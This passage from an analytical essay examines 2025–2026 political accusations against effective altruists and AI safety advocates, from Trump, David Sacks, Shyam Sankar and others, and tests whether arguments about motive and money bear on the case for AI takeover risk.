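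The following week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It names Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, although he says he isn't a member. It also mentions Bankman-Fried, and it brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without tying any of them directly to Amodei. Conservative columnists were still making similar criticisms in December, as the title of Atwell (2026), *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, suggests.

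Almost none of this addresses the takeover argument. Michael makes the claim of influence in one sentence, and his version resembles Gebru and Torres's without their historical research. "Hoax" is a stronger accusation because it means people are knowingly spreading a false story. Trump gave no evidence of that. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) quotes him a week later attributing the warnings to "the same people" who had said we would all be dead. A record of false alarms would be relevant if he could show that the same people had raised them.

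The most developed version came from Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) calls effective altruism the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety and compares its "doomsayers" to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claimed a special right to steer everyone else. The comparison raises a serious question, which AI ethics scholars also ask, about who gets to decide a technology's future. But the answer doesn't determine whether the group's warnings about danger are correct.

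### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had been making the argument about money for almost a year. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reports his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion of "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

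Grant records show that the part about the donors is broadly right. Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. These figures also appear in Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025, which gives 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. If American propaganda money explained the low American figure, the Canadian and Dutch figures should have been noticeably higher.

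Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and supports effective altruism, gave Eva Roytburg another reason to doubt the story. He said people mostly worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If a propaganda campaign had succeeded, people should have become afraid of extinction too. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is after the 2026 polls, in which large numbers of Americans said AI could destroy humanity. But those polls came after the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may explain the results better than donors' influence does.

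By September 2026 Sacks and his podcast co-hosts were suggesting that the latest wave of alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Adelstein's reply to the earlier version of this accusation also applies here: the fact that rich people agree a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

The story also fits poorly with what some on Trump's own side have done. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in the spring to let the government review their models before release. Officials may not have feared a takeover, since a government can also review a model for its usefulness to hackers. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine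 and approve the most powerful models before companies release them.

Effective altruists were involved in the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, and some of Trump's allies suspect that it is a front for big donors. They may be right about who had the idea. But Bannon loudly opposes transhumanism, so he is unlikely to have signed because he wants a posthuman future. He could have picked up the worry from effective altruists and still judged it for himself.

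### Two opposite stories about motive

Critics on the left usually say that talk of doom serves the AI industry. AI Now argued that it makes the product look all-powerful, and *Let's Be Evil* repeats Bender and Hanna's view that doomers and boosters both "obscure, rather than illuminate" what is at stake. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite took up effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Trump, by contrast, says that talk of doom would ruin the industry. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

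| | Doom talk serves the industry | Doom talk cripples the industry |
|---|---|---|
| How it is supposed to work | Companies look powerful, avoid blame and get laws that suit them | Frightened voters demand laws that stop development and let China win |
| What one would expect | Investors reward warnings, and companies welcome safety laws | Investors flee, and companies fight safety laws |
| Evidence in favour | Two months after Amodei's warning, Anthropic held what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever | Share prices fell in September, and the industry spends heavily against safety laws |

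Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the first target of spending by Leading the Future, the industry's political group, was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. If fear of catastrophe were simply good for business, the group's backers would have had no reason to attack him.

Both stories can be partly true, because companies in the industry have different interests. A safety law might help a rich laboratory that already does the required tests while hurting its smaller rivals and the firm that sells everyone chips. The tobacco industry provides a precedent that also answers Trump's question. In 2009 Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported a law that gave the US government power to regulate cigarettes. Its competitors called the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because restrictions on advertising would help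 the brand that was already ahead. Philip Morris very likely had a selfish motive, but that doesn't change the fact that cigarettes cause cancer.

In October 2025 Sacks also accused Anthropic of spreading fear so that regulators would protect it from competitors. That is close to the left's story, but it conflicts with Trump's, at least as an explanation of why Amodei in particular issues warnings. Amodei has a selfish reason to ask for regulation if it would protect Anthropic, but if it would bankrupt the company, he is speaking against his own interest. That normally makes a witness more believable, so Trump's question, taken seriously, is a reason to listen to Amodei.

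Different people could give the same warning from either motive, but neither motive does much to explain why they would believe it. A motive for saying something in public isn't a reason for believing it, and the worry about takeover is older than the industry. It is also a mistake to discredit a warning both when the industry gains from it and when the industry loses, because anyone who does so has rejected the warning before checking who profits.

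The same suspicion should extend to people who offer reassurance. Huang sells AI chips, Sankar's company sells AI software, and Sacks comes from venture capital. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and calls effective altruists' claims about AI safety "bullshit". These interests are a reason not to take such people's word that AI is safe, but if one of them argues that a takeover premise is false, the argument still deserves consideration.

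In a dispute earlier in 2026, political opponents both invoked effective altruism to discredit a position that had nothing to do with AI takeover. Anthropic had refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its AI, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It was objecting to what people might do with an obedient AI. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to push the military around. Hanna and her colleagues despise the Trump administration, but they also told their readers not to admire Anthropic for its refusal, partly because of its ties to effective altruism.

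### Attacks on the critics

Defenders of the AI safety community have made accusations too. Hughes and Sennesh, who are themselves critics of the movements, called the TESCREAL bundle a conspiracy theory. That label applies only if someone has inferred a secret plan, which Gebru and Torres haven't done. It fits Sacks's "psyop" claim much better, because that claim depends on hidden coordination, while Weiss-Blatt's map shows hundreds of groups with shared donors and similar language, not a plan.

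By contrast, Brennan's complaint that Torres conflates the seven views is about method, so it easily passes the relevance test. Anyone can check it by looking up what a particular effective altruist thinks about transhumanism.

People use Torres's past as a longtermist both for and against Torres. A host introducing Torres on Population Balance's *Highway to Hell* praised a "lived experience" of longtermism and effective altruism, as though it were a qualification. An opponent can cite the same past to call Torres a bitter convert. The facts aren't in dispute. Torres recalls disagreeing strongly when a colleague at a Cambridge research centre called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019, then coming round within a few months. Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) is a long interview about the views that followed.

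Scholars of new religions have argued for decades about how far to trust former members. The sociologist Bryan Wilson thought researchers should be very wary of them, because people who leave tend to rehearse a story that justifies their leaving. The psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi replied that in the worst cases, such as the mass deaths at Jonestown, hostile former members had been closer to the truth than sympathetic academics.

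Torres's memories of private conversations are testimony, so inside knowledge makes them more valuable and a grudge would make them less reliable. Readers can look up the published passages that Torres quotes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so a grudge alone would not damage the historical case, though evidence of misquotation would. Neither Torres's experience nor any grudge is evidence about whether AI systems will seek power.

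The attempt to trace the critics' views to theology does worst on this test. It traces their suspicion of progress back through the Romantics to Catholic and royalist Anglican writers who attacked Calvinism several centuries ago. Some of its first readers asked whether it was satire, and one asked how anybody could check it. Even if every link were sound, the history would have no bearing on the merit of Gebru's complaint that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

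A critic can distrust a person's motives without making this mistake. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a LessWrong post about Sacks's podcast, calls many of his arguments for an AI deal "Obvious Nonsense" and says many seemed to be in bad faith. It then says the deal may still have been good.
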